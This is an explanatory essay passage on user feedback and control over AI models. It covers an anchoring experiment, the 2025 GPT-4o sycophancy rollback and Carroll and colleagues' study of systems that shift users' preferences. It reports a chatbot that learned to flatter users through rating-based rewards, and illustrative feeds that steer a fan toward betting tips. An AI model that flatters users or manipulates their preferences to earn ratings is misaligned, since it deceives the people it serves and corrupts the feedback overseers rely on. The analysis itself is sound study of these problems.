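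In the experiment, people used sliders to judge 70 words for a program that predicted the star ratings of kitchen products. For 22 people, each slider started at the program's estimate, and for another 23, it started at zero.

| | Average squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from people who did not see the estimates | 1.749 |
| Feedback from people who saw the estimates | 1.744 |
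| The same feedback after discounting | 1.705 |

Discounting improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. But even without discounting, their feedback was about as useful as the other group's, so there is little sign that seeing the estimates did harm overall.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. The answers of people who had not seen the estimates still correlated with them at 0.33, presumably because both were often right. For people who had seen the estimates, the correlation was 0.46 before discounting and about zero afterwards, so the method may have removed some real agreement along with the influence of seeing them. Applying it to the people who never saw the estimates would have shown how much of the improvement came from correcting that influence.

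### Requests that conflict with the data

Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the adherence score, end their paper by questioning whether it should always be high. They write that control may not be desirable when what users want does "not comport with reality", and that systems need a way to signal the conflict. Neither of their main methods provides one. Priors make the model follow even a random request, while constraints leave such a request partly unmet with no explanation.

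How a system should respond to feedback depends on whether the data can show that the user is wrong. A system can test on new reviews whether the word "best" helps to predict a high rating. But whether airline names belong at the top of a topic's word list depends on what the user wants to do with the list, so a drop in coherence doesn't show that the user is wrong.

When the question is factual, a program can warn the user and explain the conflict. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of the word "problems", which predicts positive product reviews, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. A user who saw only the word might delete it as an obvious error, but a few typical sentences containing it could show why it was useful. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) goes further and argues that letting people control a model they don't understand may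 be dangerous.

But people may ignore warnings, and if a program often gives bad ones, its users will learn to dismiss the good ones too. Participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment rated the importance of the displayed score at 1.96 on a five-point scale, and the importance of their own knowledge of the word at 4.24. Their scepticism was partly justified, since the score was a poor guide to performance on new reviews.

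Another option is to estimate how much worse an edit would make the results before applying it. An email sorter might tell its user that deleting a word would misfile 12 more messages out of 1,000. Students in Ahn and colleagues' study saw the new ranking after every edit and still made it worse, so a preview should include this estimate as well as the new results. The estimate should be based on examples that the user isn't already tuning the program to fit. Wu and colleagues suggest a "reusable holdout", a technique that limits what each check reveals about the test examples so that people can check repeatedly without overfitting to them.

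Another suggestion is to treat corrections as uncertain evidence instead of commands. This protects the model from careless edits, but it deliberately lowers adherence. A program that does this should tell the user when it has followed a request only in part, because otherwise the control is close to a placebo.

When the request is a matter of taste, the user should be able to overrule the program. Someone who wants all of Bob's messages in the sports folder is not making a mistake, even if half of them are about work. The program could mention the work messages once and then do as the user asked.

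It isn't always clear which type of request a user is making. A student who deleted "spinach" from a YourNews profile might have thought the word irrelevant to food contamination or might have read enough about spinach. The program could ask which was true, and if the student had read enough, it could hide the stories they had already seen and keep the word in the profile.

### One rating among millions

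Someone who corrects their own email sorter changes a model that serves only them. ChatGPT's users share a model, so training it on their ratings means combining their preferences. The trained model can fit the combined ratings closely and still fail to do what a particular user wants.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained about its flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal (a score that training adjusts the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

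A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that training combines the two signals as follows, where *w* is the weight on users' ratings:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × users' rating

The numbers in the table are made up.

| Reply | Main reward | Users' rating | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.76** | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | **0.74** |

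The flattering reply wins once *w* is above 0.5, even though the replies and everyone's ratings are the same as before. Suppose 1,000 people rate the flattering reply and 900 of them approve. If one of the other 100 changed their mind, the approval rate would rise from 90 to 90.1 percent. Someone who dislikes flattery could rate every flattering reply down for months and see no difference.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone, looking at their combined ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model had seemed slightly "off" to some expert testers, but the favourable results from users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

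The user test had a weakness similar to that of the 100 film reviews. It relied partly on the same kind of rating the model had just been trained to earn, so good results were weak evidence that the model had improved. The expert testers offered a more independent check, and in this case their impressions were a better guide than the statistics. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of their work as "vibe checks" and takes it as evidence that the AI industry runs on "vibes".

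How much the ratings contributed is less certain. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer, more cautious account, it said that the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Training several versions of the model, each with a different change left out, would be a good way to find the cause.

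Pooling users' ratings can make sense because one person's ratings are too few to train a large model, and many faults, such as a wrong date, are faults for everyone. It becomes a problem when people want different things. A user who dislikes flattery can ask ChatGPT to remember that, which may give them more control than any number of thumbs-down ratings.

A company could also collect feedback later, for example by asking users after a week whether the advice helped. That would give them time to discover that a pleasant answer was a bad one. But if a week of flattery has changed what users want from an assistant, their later ratings may be unreliable too.

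### Systems that change what users want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system can change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Most training methods represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the system's actions can then affect both the world and the person's state.

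Suppose a video feed shows a football fan one video a day for two days, and the fan rates each out of ten. The ratings depend on whether the fan has already watched a video of match predictions. (The example is made up.)

| Video | Rating at first | Rating after watching match predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Match highlights | 6 | 3 |
| Match predictions | 6 | 6 |
| Betting tips | 1 | 9 |

The feed chooses the two videos that will earn the highest total. The next table compares three of its options. The last two columns show the scores for both videos under the fan's original ratings and then under the changed ones.

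| First day, second day | Total of the ratings given at the time | Total by the original ratings | Total by the changed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights, highlights | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Predictions, predictions | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Predictions, betting tips | **15** | 7 | 15 |

The feed chooses predictions and then betting tips. Each day, it shows a video that the fan rates at least as highly as any other, so it appears to follow the ratings perfectly. Yet it has led the fan to betting tips, which the fan originally rated 1 out of 10. The feed can do this without any intention to manipulate, just by learning that people who watch predictions tend to give higher ratings afterwards.

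How many steps a system plans ahead affects which kinds of influence it has reason to use. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who at first scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he scores further exposure at +100. The scores sum to zero after two steps, so a system has a reason to convert him only if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem, though. A feed that optimised only today's rating could still show match predictions on the first day, because they tie with highlights, and betting tips on the second. Optimising for the short term also favours clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

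### Which preferences should count

To call the feed's choice wrong, someone has to decide which of the fan's preferences matter. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding this and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The table summarises five of these standards.

| Standard | Argument for it | Similar approaches | Main difficulty |
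|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Initial preferences | The system should serve the person who started using it | Learning a user's preferences once, then training on them | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Later preferences | People often judge better in hindsight | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers | Can approve any influence that succeeds |
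| Reflective preferences | People's actual wishes include mistakes | Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" | Someone has to decide what the person would want |
| Agreement among all of a person's possible preferences | No version of the person is worse off | Carroll and colleagues' own proposal | Often allows the system to do nothing |

The betting tips were a mistake if we judge them by the fan's initial preferences. This standard is attractive for user control because it relies on what the user asked for before the system had any influence. But people sometimes change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served only his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

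An assistant that serves a user's initial preferences can still influence the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

Judging a system by the user's later preferences allows for what the user has learned. Someone who complained about a demanding tutor may be grateful a year later. But the fan who now enjoys betting tips may also be grateful, so gratitude alone doesn't distinguish good teaching from successful manipulation. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy as a similar problem. If people rate an answer after reading it, a model can get a higher rating either by helping them or by persuading them.

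Reflective preferences are what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky applies this idea to humanity as a whole. A fan who knew the odds of losing money might reject the betting tips, regardless of how they rate them now. But the system can't ask this better-informed person, so its developer has to decide which facts and which kind of reflection count, and may mistake its own values for the user's.

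To avoid choosing among a person's preferences, Carroll and colleagues propose that an action is acceptable only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. For Bob, only inaction is acceptable. Suppose the football fan would watch highlights on both days without the feed, which would score 12 by the original ratings and 6 by the changed ones. Showing predictions and then betting tips is unacceptable because it scores only 7 by the original ratings. Showing predictions on both days is acceptable because it scores 12 by both sets of ratings, and no other acceptable option scores higher.

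That result is not entirely reassuring, because the fan never sees a betting tip but still ends up wanting one. Someone trying to stay away from gambling could reasonably object even though both sets of ratings are favorable, since the ratings apply to the videos and not to the change in the fan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't directly express preferences about one's own preferences, and suggest adding them.

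These examples prove that such influence can be a system's best strategy, but they don't prove that real systems use it often. The GPT-4o update partly fits the theory, since OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But users may have already liked flattery, in which case the model exploited a preference without creating it. The 2026 TikTok audit can't settle the question for feeds because it used scripted accounts with fixed interests, which could show how the feed responded to an account but not how a person responds to the feed.

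A direct test would randomly assign people to different feeds or to none. Researchers would ask participants what they want to see before the experiment, at the end, and again after several weeks without the feed. The group with no feed would show how much preferences change without one. If people's answers returned to what they were before the experiment during the break, that would suggest the feed had produced a temporary craving, though the same could happen after a good influence wore off.

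Users could choose in advance which of their conflicting preferences a system should follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order some. The assistant has to disobey one of the two requests. When Alice gives the first instruction, the assistant could ask how she wants to be able to cancel it, and she might choose a one-day delay. She could still change her mind, but a craving that passed within a day would not cancel the rule.
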